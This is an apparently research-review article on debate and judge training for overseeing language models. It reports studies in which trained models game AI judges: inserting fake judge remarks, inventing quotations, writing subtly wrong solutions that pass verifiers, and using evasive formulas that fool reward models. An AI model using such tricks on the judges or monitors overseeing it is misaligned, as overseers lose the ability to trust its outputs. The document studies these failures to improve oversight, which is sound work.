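The researchers tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the verdicts always match the ground truth and 0 when they are unrelated to it. They did not rely on the share of correct verdicts because a useless judge can still be right most of the time. Suppose 75 of every 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of the right ones and 90 per cent of the wrong ones. Its verdicts would be correct 70 per cent of the time, but the coefficient would be 0. The coefficient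 fell steadily in the baseline runs and held up for much longer in the debate runs.

Some of that delay could come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower training alone would not explain why debate reached a higher peak.

### One trick for every problem

Without a critic, Alice learned to insert remarks into her solutions as though the judge or Bob had written them. About 90 per cent of her answers contained such remarks 30 per cent of the way through training, and almost all did by 60 per cent. She also wrote in an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Since the judge never changed, this decline came entirely from what Alice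 had learned to write.

The trick kept working, as the zero-learning case would suggest. It was also easy to reuse, because the same remark can go into an answer about geometry or one about probability. Mathematical skill transfers less easily. Kenton and colleagues found that a model trained on ground truth earned much more reward on its training problems than on new ones, while a model trained on the judge's verdicts earned similar rewards on both. When they cut the training data to a fifth, the gap widened a lot for the model trained on ground truth and only a little for the one trained on the judge's verdicts. They suggest that the judge's errors may be much the same across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a debater that finds a trick once can use it on problems it has never seen, and even a few exploitable training problems could do a lot of damage.

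Two attempts to help the judge without adding a critic made matters worse. When the judge chose between two solutions instead of assessing one, Alice learned to exploit the judge faster. When Alice had to write short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell more quickly.

### What the critic learned

In the debate runs, Alice did not develop the impersonations, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out steps she had really skipped and claims she had not justified, and the judge found these objections convincing. He also learned to quibble about wording, for instance by asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

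Early in training, Bob often admitted that a solution was right. Later he rarely did, even though his standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge. He ended up behaving the same way in runs where his instructions were to present the strongest possible case against Alice, so the reward affected his behavior more than the instructions did.

The same was true of Alice. In one test, she had instructions to give wrong answers. At first she did, sometimes so clumsily that she mentioned the instruction in her solution. With training, her accuracy recovered to about its usual peak, whether or not Bob was there. Kenton and colleagues think solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. They describe this as a mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive through earlier training might be harder to correct than one following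 a prompt.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

Bob could exploit the judge too. The judge favoured long critiques, so in preliminary runs without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. When the judge rejects right and wrong solutions alike, Alice gets the same low reward for both, so she has little incentive to produce correct ones.

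The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, and Bob lost reward in proportion to any excess. His hidden reasoning still had no length limit. Accuracy developed similarly under all three limits. At 150 words, however, Bob wrote more aggressively, with bold type and emphatic language, and he occasionally dominated the debate.

Kenton and colleagues now think that debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless something restricts the players. Like Pricewatch's cap on shipping charges, the restriction blocks one tactic without making anyone better at recognising it. It also cuts honest explanations short.

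Even with a word limit, Bob keeps the advantage of reading Alice's solution before he writes. He can fit his attack to it, while she has to prepare for any attack he might make. Kenton and colleagues see this as partly desirable because it pushes Alice to write solutions that can withstand strong criticism.

Winning honestly is hard for Bob. In separate runs, the researchers kept Alice fixed and trained Bob with the ground truth. When they rewarded him for classifying her answers as right or wrong, he learned to do this well. When they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the right verdict, he improved only slowly. He could recognise many errors that he struggled to convince the judge of, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were noisy or because it rarely changed its verdict.

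### Looking for a cycle

If Bob kept inventing tricks and Alice kept learning to answer them, the advantage might pass back and forth. Bob's overall win rate is not enough to check this, because it stays level both when neither player changes and when both improve at the same pace.

Kenton and colleagues therefore paired each version of Alice with versions of Bob from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. Later versions of Alice won more often against the same Bob until about 40 per cent of the way through training, and later versions of Bob did better against the same Alice for roughly the first 25 per cent. After that, neither player improved consistently, and there was no clear cycle.

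This is evidence against the idea that Bob and Alice kept developing new tricks and new answers, at least with a frozen judge and short critiques. But the paired opponents were only 5 per cent of the training run apart, so the test can't show whether a late version of Alice could still answer Bob's earliest tricks. A stalemate also doesn't mean that both sides had found the best way to play. The researchers don't know why Alice's accuracy levelled off below the ceiling, but they suspect that Alice and Bob may interfere with each other's learning because they share one model.

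### A weaker judge and an extra round

To see how much the judge's own ability mattered, Kenton and colleagues weakened it by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems independently. Without a critic, Alice learned to exploit this judge faster than the standard one. A critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and a rebuttal from Alice, which had not helped under the standard judge, slowed it further. With the rebuttal, training under the weakened judge nearly matched the accuracy of ordinary debate under the standard one.

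The debates that produced this result were poor. Facing the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely accused her of misreading the problem, and the judge often accepted his claims. Alice resorted to capital letters and accusations of her own in her rebuttals. Even so, the exchange drew the judge's attention back to the mathematics, and its verdicts became more accurate. Apparently, two dishonest speakers can leave a judge better informed than one can, provided each has a reason to expose the other.

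### Critics who object to everything

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work. They trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to propose and criticise solutions to competition problems, with a much smaller Llama model as the judge. With this weak judge, the proposer's accuracy on new problems rose more than it did without a critic, but less than it did with ground truth.

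The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected correct ones more and more often. In a longer version of the debate, the critic at first agreed with the proposer and then attacked in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly with a stronger judge.

The proposer improved even though the verdicts got worse, because the training algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem and needs only a difference in their rewards. Suppose the critic is so persuasive that the judge accepts only 10 per cent of correct solutions and 2 per cent of wrong ones. The judge would be wrong about most correct solutions, but they would still earn five times as much reward on average as wrong ones. The proposer would stop learning only if that difference disappeared.

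Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference in results mainly to task difficulty. The Qwen model could already solve most of the easier problems that Wells and colleagues used, and could judge solutions to them well. Kenton's team thinks this is why Wells's team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or word fragments. When most solutions are right, a critic that can earn reward only by defeating them has little to gain from honest criticism.

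Other differences may matter as much. The critics in the Wells experiment could write several times as many words as Bob, and their judge was a weaker model. Having the last word can't be the whole explanation, because Bob also had it in the two-turn debates. Wells and colleagues also published results from only one random seed, which they present as an illustration. Because the experiments differ in all these ways at once, comparing them can't show which difference was decisive.

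### Does the critic have to learn too?

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues also tried keeping the critic, Bob, fixed while Alice trained. This worked no better than having no critic, and they concluded that Bob has to learn alongside her.

In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment reached a different result without training any models. For each of 28 questions in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles, the group sampled 50 solutions from Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model scored every pair. The group could then calculate what would happen if the proposer and the critic each submitted the best of several attempts. With ten attempts, for example, the proposer would submit one of its ten highest-scoring solutions about 89 per cent of the time.

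On the programming and proof questions, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic counteracted this, but whether the critic gave its most damaging critique or an ordinary one made no measurable difference.

These findings may be compatible. Choosing among existing answers can't make a rare behaviour common, as training did with Alice's impersonations, or apply a trick learned on one question to another. A fixed critic might therefore handle a model's ordinary mistakes but fail once the model has learned what that critic misses. Arcadia Alignment accepts that a better critic may help only when the proposer is under more pressure, and its set of questions may have been too small to show a modest benefit.

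An earlier training experiment also suggests that an opponent can help without being good at refutation. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to debate short stories that the judge could not read. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo, trained on human verdicts and then left unchanged. Each debater had to defend an assigned answer. As the debaters improved, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training consultants, who had no opponent, did not make the judge more accurate.

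During training, debaters came to quote almost twice as many words from the story, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. Arnesen and colleagues then had another model, GPT-4o, judge the arguments. The debaters with the highest win rates under the original judge also did best with GPT-4o, a correlation of 0.98. The correlation for consultants was 0.51, which suggests that they had learned some tricks that worked mainly on the original judge.

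Replies to the opponent added little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77 per cent of the time after a debate, and 75 per cent of the time after reading side-by-side arguments from two consultants who had not seen each other's case. Competition seems to have helped mostly by teaching the debaters to present evidence, because an unsupported claim looks weak next to a well-supported one.

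### How long does a frozen judge hold out?

Some frozen judges take more effort to fool than others. Wang (October 2026) measured this in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, using small models and school mathematics problems. A model with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters wrote solutions and, with no critic involved, a frozen judge answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the final answer was correct.

Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80 per cent of right answers before training. The share of wrong answers it accepted at that point is *F*₀, and the share it accepted later is *F*. The fooled fraction is then

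*h* = (*F* − *F*₀) / (1 − *F*₀)

It is 0 if training has not made the judge any easier to fool, and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. The table gives the results for the smaller of the two models in training. The last two columns cover steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Steps until *h* reached 0.3 | Wrong answers accepted later | *h* later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
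| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 43% | 13 | 99% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 45% | 14 | 99% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 17 | 86% | 0.82 |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 27% | 17 | 89% | 0.85 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 45% | 19 | 91% | 0.83 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 28% | 23 | 76% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 49 | 47% | 0.37 |

None of these judges learns, so the differences between them reflect how hard the debater had to search and how much it found. In market terms, these are differences in the cost of confusion, not in learning speed. Within each family of models, the larger judge was harder to fool, but size was a poor predictor across families. The three largest judges ended up with fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

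Training against a fixed judge did not raise the debaters' average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 pairings of model and judge. Against the weakest judge, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33 to 2 per cent, while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 62 to 100 per cent. Many of the errors that judges accepted were ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions. For example, the strongest judge approved a solution in which the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

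When Wang repeated the training with ground truth as the reward, the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so its earlier lack of progress was due to the judge. The smaller model made no clear progress with ground truth either, so the judges alone can't explain why it failed to improve under them.

Kenton and colleagues argue that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. They tested this by lowering the judge's ability, which also widened the gap between the two models. Wang tried to separate the effect of the judge's ability from the effect of the gap by comparing pairs of models. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge was further ahead of the 0.5-billion model than the 7-billion judge was ahead of the 1.5-billion model. If the gap determined how quickly judges were fooled, the 3-billion judge's fooled fraction should have taken at least as long to reach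 0.3. Instead, it reached 0.3 about 2.6 times sooner.

That comparison favours the judge's own ability as the explanation, but 12 pairings with two to four runs each are too few to settle it. Only one judge was smaller than the model in training, and it solved the problems about as well as that model did. Wang's judges also gave one-word verdicts without reasoning, and the largest had eight billion parameters. A developer therefore can't use the steps in the table to predict how long a modern judge would last, especially one helped by a critic.

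### Judges that reason before they decide

Reasoning makes a frozen judge harder to exploit, but it can also make the exploitation harder to notice. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) first trained small judges to imitate a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They then kept those judges fixed while training other models to earn high scores from them on general requests such as essays and advice. The larger model scored the results independently.

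Every judge that scored without reasoning ended up giving high scores to answers that the larger model scored low. Bigger judges only delayed this. With judges that reasoned before scoring, the scores from the larger model kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Someone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that reasoning had solved the problem.

Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 of the model's answers and found that all of them followed an evasive, self-justifying formula that fooled the larger judge as well. The formula also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the model's creative writing to a competitor's about 90 per cent of the time in a standard comparison. The larger judge still failed to detect the pattern after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn about it. The reasoning judges had made the first trick hard to find,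 but once the model found it, the model could use it in every answer.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a change to the judge's procedure that helped much more. A Qwen model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers, and trained on those judgements. The share of answers it approved rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while its accuracy stayed near 20 per cent. The judge was not strictly frozen, because the model judged itself. But when Zhou froze the original version and showed it the new wrong answers, it accepted 89 per cent of them, compared with 65 per cent of the wrong answers from before training. A panel of three models from different developers still accepted 55 per cent of the new wrong answers.

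Zhou then had the judge commit to its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one. The share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell from 72 per cent to about 1 per cent. Just telling the judge to recompute the answer had not helped, apparently because the judge let the proposed answer guide its working.

A judge can use this method only on problems that it can solve. If it solves each problem independently and accepts only answers that match its own exactly, it will approve a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Zhou shows that the judge's rate of false approvals can't exceed its error rate on those problems. In Zhou's experiment that limit was about 7 per cent. For a judge that could solve only one problem in ten, the limit would be 90 per cent, and it would also reject most of the right answers.

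## Do retrained judge models become harder to fool?

To stop a debater from reusing a trick, a developer could collect the wrong answers that fooled the judge, label them as wrong and train the judge on them. Whether this makes the judge harder to fool in the long run depends on how much harder the next trick is to find.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI repeatedly retrained small language models, which they call verifiers, on a larger model's solutions to school mathematics problems. The larger model had written these solutions to fool the verifiers. Their paper, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, came out two years before Kenton and colleagues' experiment with a frozen judge.

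### One round of the game

The larger model, called the prover, writes solutions in two roles, and the verifier scores each solution. In its helpful role, the prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In its sneaky role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing. Each round has three steps:

1. The researchers train the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
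2. They keep the verifier fixed and train the prover against it in both roles.
3. They add the prover's new solutions, right and wrong, to the verifier's examples and begin the next round.

Both models return to their original state at the start of each round, so only the mixture of examples carries over. The number of examples per problem and the amount of verifier training stay the same from round to round. A later verifier can therefore improve only if its examples are more useful.

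This is almost the opposite of the full reset in Carlin and Manso's model. The verifier relearns the earlier tricks in every round because its training examples still include solutions that used them. Since the experiment's design protects it against old tricks, how well it detects new ones is a more informative test.

The prover's reward depends on *V*′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role:

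- If *V*′ is positive and the solution suits the role, the reward is *V*′.
- If *V*′ is positive but the solution does not suit the role, the reward is −*V*′.
- If *V*′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1.

A helpful prover therefore gets −1 for a correct solution that the verifier finds less convincing than average. Kirchner and colleagues chose this rule because it worked better in practice, although it departs from their theory.

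In theory, the ideal outcome is both complete and sound. Completeness means that the helpful prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, whichever prover wrote it. Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits to a strategy first and the provers then respond as well as they can, the game is in equilibrium exactly when both properties hold. The proof allows the provers to be any functions, and it does not show that training real models will reach the equilibrium.

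Unlike a debate judge, the verifier reads one solution at a time, and no opponent points out the solution's mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues therefore compare their setup to consultancy. Any improvement has to come from the verifier's training.

### New attackers against finished verifiers

In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover eventually wrote wrong solutions that scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. This took more training steps in each successive round. But the two roles share one model, so interference between them could have caused the delay.

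To check this, the researchers trained three kinds of attacker against the finished verifiers from five rounds. The first had the same reward as the sneaky prover. The second received the verifier's score for every wrong solution and a fixed penalty for every correct one. The third was trained only to maximise the verifier's score, whether or not its solutions were correct. The first two succeeded if 95 per cent of their solutions were wrong and scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The third succeeded if its accuracy fell below 20 per cent.

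All three generally took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. The verifier's size also mattered, and the table gives it as a fraction of the computation that went into the prover. The table combines results from the main game and the separate attackers.

| Relative size of verifier | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable and produced weak provers |
| 1/1,000 | Two of the three attackers could still find exploits until the fifth round |
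| 1/100 | After the first round, no attacker found an exploit within 8,000 steps |
| Equal to the prover | The verifier did not become more robust over the rounds |

The largest verifier's failure is surprising. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that it failed because a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself, but they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. If their explanation is right, a developer can't protect a judge just by making it as capable as the model it supervises.

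These attacks are good evidence that the gains extend beyond tricks the verifier has seen. Each attacker searched for any remaining weakness, and two had rewards that the verifier had not faced in training. But all the attackers came from the same family of models and worked on the same kind of problem, and Kirchner and colleagues describe their tests as far from complete.

Retraining increased the number of steps needed to find a new way to confuse the verifier. For the verifier at 1/100, the search found none within the limit of 8,000 steps, though an attacker allowed more steps might have succeeded.

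### Learning about correctness or about style

Retraining helped more under some rewards than others. If the sneaky prover writes in a recognisable style, a verifier can score well on its examples by rejecting that style, without learning to detect mistakes. An attacker that writes differently would then get past it.

Kirchner and colleagues measured this by training a very small model to tell which role had written a solution. Its accuracy was almost perfect by the end of the first round but no better than chance in the last, so the verifier had to rely on something other than style to detect the sneaky prover.

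Kirchner and colleagues also ran the whole game with the reward that gives a fixed penalty whenever a solution does not suit the prover's role. The two roles then kept distinct styles throughout. The sneaky prover needed fewer steps to succeed in the third round than in the first, and the number did not start rising again until about the fifth. The researchers suspect that the verifier had mostly learned to recognise the styles.

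A third version of the game resembles ordinary training on a judge's verdicts. The prover has no roles and maximises the verifier's score until its accuracy falls below 20 per cent. The researchers then add correctly labelled solutions from the whole run to the verifier's examples. For most verifier sizes, the prover took longer to reach that point in later rounds. But when attackers using the other two rewards tested these verifiers, the later ones were more robust only in some cases.

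How well a judge's learning carries over therefore depends on which mistakes it has seen. A judge that has learned only from a model trying to please it may be poorly prepared for one that deliberately gives wrong answers.

### Mistakes that are harder for people to see

As the verifiers improved, the sneaky prover's errors became subtler. One solution from the first round adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours to 150 minutes, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. A solution from a later round calculates how many gallons of paint two flatmates need to cover 1,150 square feet if each gallon covers 400. It adds up the area correctly but divides 1,150 by 400 to get 3.25 instead of about 2.9, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three. The rest of the solution follows correctly from that mistake.

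GPT-4's ratings of short passages show the same change. The worst passage in each wrong solution stayed clearly flawed, but the average quality of the passages rose from round to round.

Kirchner and colleagues also asked ten people to judge sneaky solutions, allowing one minute per solution. Their accuracy was fairly high at first and fell over the rounds. The researchers call this pilot study potentially flawed because people saw the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue could explain the decline, but practice is unlikely to, since it would probably have made people more accurate.

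The main human study is more reliable but covers only the helpful prover. 75 people made almost 16,000 judgements. They had 45 seconds for each and saw the rounds in random order. They judged solutions from later rounds more accurately and more quickly. Training against a small verifier had made honest solutions easier for people to check, even though no person was involved in it.

A developer would release the helpful prover and keep the sneaky one for testing, so subtler lies need not reach users. But a model trained only to win a judge's approval has no separate helpful role. If retraining the judge blocks the model's crude tricks and the model finds a subtle one, people may have more trouble noticing the problem.

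### The cost in accuracy

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Training only for correct answers doesn't reward clear writing. In their experiment, a model trained this way began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions later became largely unintelligible. Even people who could recognise a good solution from the original model judged the trained model's solutions more slowly and less accurately.

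The prover-verifier game kept solutions about as easy to check as they had been before training, but it raised accuracy less than training on answers alone did. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60 per cent for the helpful prover and 80 per cent for the model trained on answers alone.

Kim and Lee train one model, the solver, only to get the right answer. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution in a form that the verifier can check, keeping the final answer. A sneaky translator writes convincing solutions with wrong answers, and the verifier learns to tell these from the first translator's solutions.

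Kim and Lee tested this with a Llama model of seven billion parameters and a verifier of 1.5 billion. The solver answered 57.0 per cent of test problems correctly alone and 56.9 per cent with its translator. A prover trained in a version of the original game answered only 22.3 per cent correctly. This figure probably exaggerates the legibility tax, because the prover had to write its solution without working through the problem first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low accuracy.

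The translator also preserves the solver's mistakes. About 43 per cent of its solutions support a wrong answer, and the verifier still has to reject them. Kim and Lee ran two rounds, and the sneaky translator took longer to find convincing wrong solutions in the second. This suggests that the verifier had improved, but it is only one comparison with one kind of attacker. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

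The choice of examples could matter more over a longer run. Kirchner and colleagues weighted all earlier rounds equally, while Kim and Lee gave each round twice the weight of the one before. After ten rounds of Kim and Lee's weighting, solutions from the first round would make up only about 0.1 per cent of the examples. The verifier might then forget the earliest tricks, and a prover could easily bring them back.

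### Who supplies the right answers?

Both versions of the game rely on known correct answers. The researchers label each solution by comparing its final answer with the correct one, and the provers' rewards depend on the same labels. Kim and Lee also show the sneaky translator the correct answer so that it can avoid giving that answer by accident.

The main objection to treating these results as a solution for debate is that a developer with ground truth could reward the debaters directly.

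The objection is strongest when a developer cares only about the final answer. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, rewarding the model directly for correct answers made its solutions unreadable, so a retrained verifier can still be useful when someone needs to check the reasoning. A developer might also retrain the judge on questions with known answers and then use it on questions without them. Kirchner and colleagues hope this will work, especially if the training questions are varied, but they used only one dataset and did not test for such transfer.

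People could supply the labels instead, but the judge would then be trained on their mistakes. The pilot study suggests that this problem could get worse over time. Suppose people notice 90 per cent of crude errors in early rounds but only 60 per cent of subtle ones in later rounds. The share of wrong solutions labelled as correct would then rise from 10 to 40 per cent, just as the judge came to depend on finer distinctions.

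### Updating the critic

Another approach keeps the source of ground truth fixed and retrains the critic that decides what to check. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write short biographies or computer programs and another to criticise them. The critic names one likely error, such as a wrong date of birth or an input that would make a program fail, and an external tool checks it. The critic gets a reward of 1 and the writer 0 if the critic is right, and the rewards are reversed if it is wrong.

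Kenton's critic, Bob, could earn reward by bluffing because a language model decided whether he had won. Here, a bluff earns reward only if the checking tool makes a mistake.

Wu and colleagues compared this critic with a frozen one. In the programming experiment, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3 to 33.9 per cent after three rounds, while the updated critic's share stayed above 39 per cent. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, the writer's score rose from 91.5 to 93.3 per cent with the updated critic and to 92.1 per cent with the frozen one. The two final scores differ by only two problems, so the change in detection is more informative.

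The results for biographies are less clear at first sight.

| Critic | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Frozen | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Updated | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

With the frozen critic, the writer produced a slightly higher share of correct facts, partly by including fewer facts. Wu and colleagues regard the improvement as superficial, though it might matter to a reader who wanted a short, reliable biography.

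The critics' accusations differed much more. By the end of training, about 81 per cent of the facts the frozen critic challenged were true. Picking facts at random from the finished biographies would have given about 82 per cent, so the frozen critic seems to have become nearly useless. For the updated critic, the figure was only about 60 per cent, although the biographies contained a similar share of errors. The comparison is approximate because the challenges come from training and the biographies from a later test.

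The updated critic learned from the writer's latest work, so these results show that it could keep up with one changing opponent, but not how long the finished critic would last against a new writer trained to evade it.

Wu and colleagues also show that their method depends heavily on the checking tool. When they replaced the tool's results with random labels, the share of correct facts fell to 60.7 per cent, slightly below its starting level. A good critic can still reduce the number of checks that training needs. With a larger model, their method used about 77,000 checks and reached 88.9 per cent correct facts, while a method that checked every fact used about 439,000 and reached 86.7 per cent.

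### Retraining reward models

Developers already retrain judges in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. That model scores a language model's responses during training. When the language model produces responses that score well but people dislike, developers can collect new comparisons and train the reward model again.

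*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies this process over several rounds with AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback. Exploitation of the reward model tended to decrease with each round as the model's scores came closer to the true preferences, but the improvements also became smaller.

The results also depended on how the language model was initialized each round. Restarting from the original model was reliable but limited how far training could go. Other methods often failed to undo exploitation from earlier rounds, so a better judge may not correct a model that has already learned to fool the old one. Kirchner and colleagues avoided this problem by resetting the prover to its original state every round, which a developer with a long and expensive training run might not want to do.

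A developer can search for a reward model's weaknesses before a language model learns to exploit them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) does this by generating responses that mislead a reward model and adding them to its training data. The resulting reward models were harder to exploit, and the language models trained with them performed better. Unlike the prover-verifier game, this method does not need an exact answer checker, so a developer can use it for more kinds of task.

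*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also trained language models against adversarially trained reward models. This is a better test than repeating the original attacks because the training can expose new weaknesses in the reward model. The resulting language models drifted less from their starting behaviour than models trained against an ordinary reward model, and another language model preferred their responses. Increasing the adversarial training from medium to high strength made no statistically significant difference to those preferences.

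These findings are encouraging but indirect. A language model may drift less because it has found fewer exploits or because it has learned less. Another language model's preferences are not ground truth either, since Liu and colleagues found that one evasive formula could fool several judges at once.

### A judge trained on debates

In *Beyond Risk Cues*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a judge on debates, whereas the games and reward models above don't show the judge an exchange between opponents. Their system decides whether an online video is promoting a scam. Two debaters argue opposite sides and can reply to each other. Software checks that their quotations come from the video, but the judge has to decide whether the quotations support their conclusions.

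A larger model, GPT-5.5, wrote arguments for both sides of a debate about each video. The debater learned from these examples to argue either side. The judge then learned from labelled debates, some written by GPT-5.5 and some by the trained debater.

A debater might argue unusually well about videos it had studied in training, and the researchers did not want the judge to learn from unrealistically good arguments. They split the training videos into two halves, trained a debater on each half, and had each debater argue about the other half. The judge therefore learned from debates about videos that were new to the debater, as they would be when the system was in use.

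Wang and colleagues measured how often a misleading argument changed a correct verdict into a wrong one. The table compares an untrained judge, a judge trained on labelled videos without debates, and a judge trained on debates. In one test, the judge read only a misleading opening statement, and in the other, it read both sides' openings and replies.

| Judge | Training | Misled by one side | Misled after hearing both sides |
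|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 8 billion | None | 8.5% | 4.1% |
| Qwen, 8 billion | Labelled videos | 12.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen, 8 billion | Debates | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| GLM, 9 billion | None | 57.6% | 10.5% |
| GLM, 9 billion | Labelled videos | 12.2% | 2.3% |
| GLM, 9 billion | Debates | 4.4% | 0.2% |

Training on labelled videos raised the Qwen judge's accuracy at identifying scams from 82.3 to 92.7 per cent, but a single misleading argument then changed its correct verdicts more often than before. Training on debates gave a similar accuracy of 93.4 per cent and much greater resistance to such arguments.

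The judge also kept most of its accuracy without any debate, and was right 93.3 per cent of the time when it saw only the video. It seems to have learned something from the arguments that it could use on its own. Debates still helped with innocent videos that looked suspicious, reducing false alarms from 6.1 to 4.4 per cent.

This carry-over was tested on new videos but not on new kinds of deception, because the misleading arguments in the test came from the same GPT-5.5 process as those in training. Wang and colleagues selected the arguments most likely to fool an untrained Qwen judge and did not train an attacker against the trained judge. Kirchner's separate attackers are a harder test because they could look for whatever the verifier had failed to learn. The scam judge also needed ground truth, which came from human reviewers who checked the label of every video.

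### Retraining the judge or giving it an opponent

Kenton and colleagues think that, as AI systems become more capable, debate is more likely to keep working than repeated updates to the reward model, because debate uses the model in training to help the judge. When that model becomes better at constructing a false argument, it may also become better at finding the flaw in one. A retrained judge gets no such help and has to learn about each new deception from labelled examples.

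The prover-verifier results partly support this view. Very small verifiers did not work, so a judge that stays the same size while the prover grows may eventually become too weak to judge it. But Kirchner's verifiers improved even against provers with 100 or 1,000 times their computation, a larger gap than a developer would face when using last year's model to judge this year's. An opponent can also mislead the judge, as Bob did when his critiques had no word limit.

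Kenton and colleagues present their view as an expectation because the judge in their main experiment never changed. Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions when he was trained on ground-truth labels, which shows that a model of his ability can become a better judge when such labels exist. But Alice stayed fixed in those runs, so they don't show whether he could have kept up if she had also been learning to fool him.

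In the scam-video results, training the judge on debates protected it more than letting it hear an opponent, and combining the two helped most. Hearing the other side lowered the untrained Qwen judge's misled rate from 8.5 to 4.1 per cent, while training lowered it to 2.2 per cent even when only the misleading side spoke. The GLM judge's rate fell from 57.6 to 10.5 per cent with an opponent and to 4.4 per cent with training alone. However, GPT-5.5 knew the correct label when it wrote the honest side's replies, and no debater was learning from the judge's verdicts. The figures therefore don't show which method would last longer if debaters were trained against the judge.

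A direct comparison would train similar models with equal computing budgets. Some would debate an opponent before a frozen judge, and others would train against a judge that researchers kept retraining. The interpretation of the result would depend largely on where the labels came from. If the retrained judge learned from ground truth and the debate judge did not, better results from retraining might only reflect access to the correct answers.

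## Do human judges improve with practice?

A debate can help someone answer one question correctly without making them better at judging the next debate. To tell whether a person's judging has improved, an experimenter has to follow that person through many debates and rule out other reasons for a change, such as easier questions or less skilful dishonest debaters.

### The effect of a single debate

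Carro and colleagues measured how much people were helped on a single question. Their human experiments had 507 participants in five conditions, but the main result comes from 92 people who each read one debate and answered the same question before and after it. The number who answered correctly rose from 38 (41.3 per cent) to 53 (57.6 per cent). Another 80 people questioned a single adviser instead, and the number who answered correctly went from 41 to 39.

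Some of the debate group's gain could be chance, because fewer than half started out right and guessing again would tend to bring the group back towards 50 per cent. But 19 people corrected a mistake and only 4 switched from a right answer to a wrong one. If everyone had been guessing again, more of the 38 who started out right would have switched.

Two other groups read a debate on their own before discussing it, one with other people and one with two language models. Before the discussion, accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent in one group and from 50.5 to 54.3 per cent in the other. Carro and colleagues found neither gain statistically significant. Combining all three groups gives a gain of about 10 percentage points, which is probably a better estimate of the effect of one debate than the main group's 16 points.

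People who heard a single adviser became more confident without becoming more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 58 to 68 for people who heard a debate. Someone going by confidence alone would have concluded that the adviser helped more than the debate.

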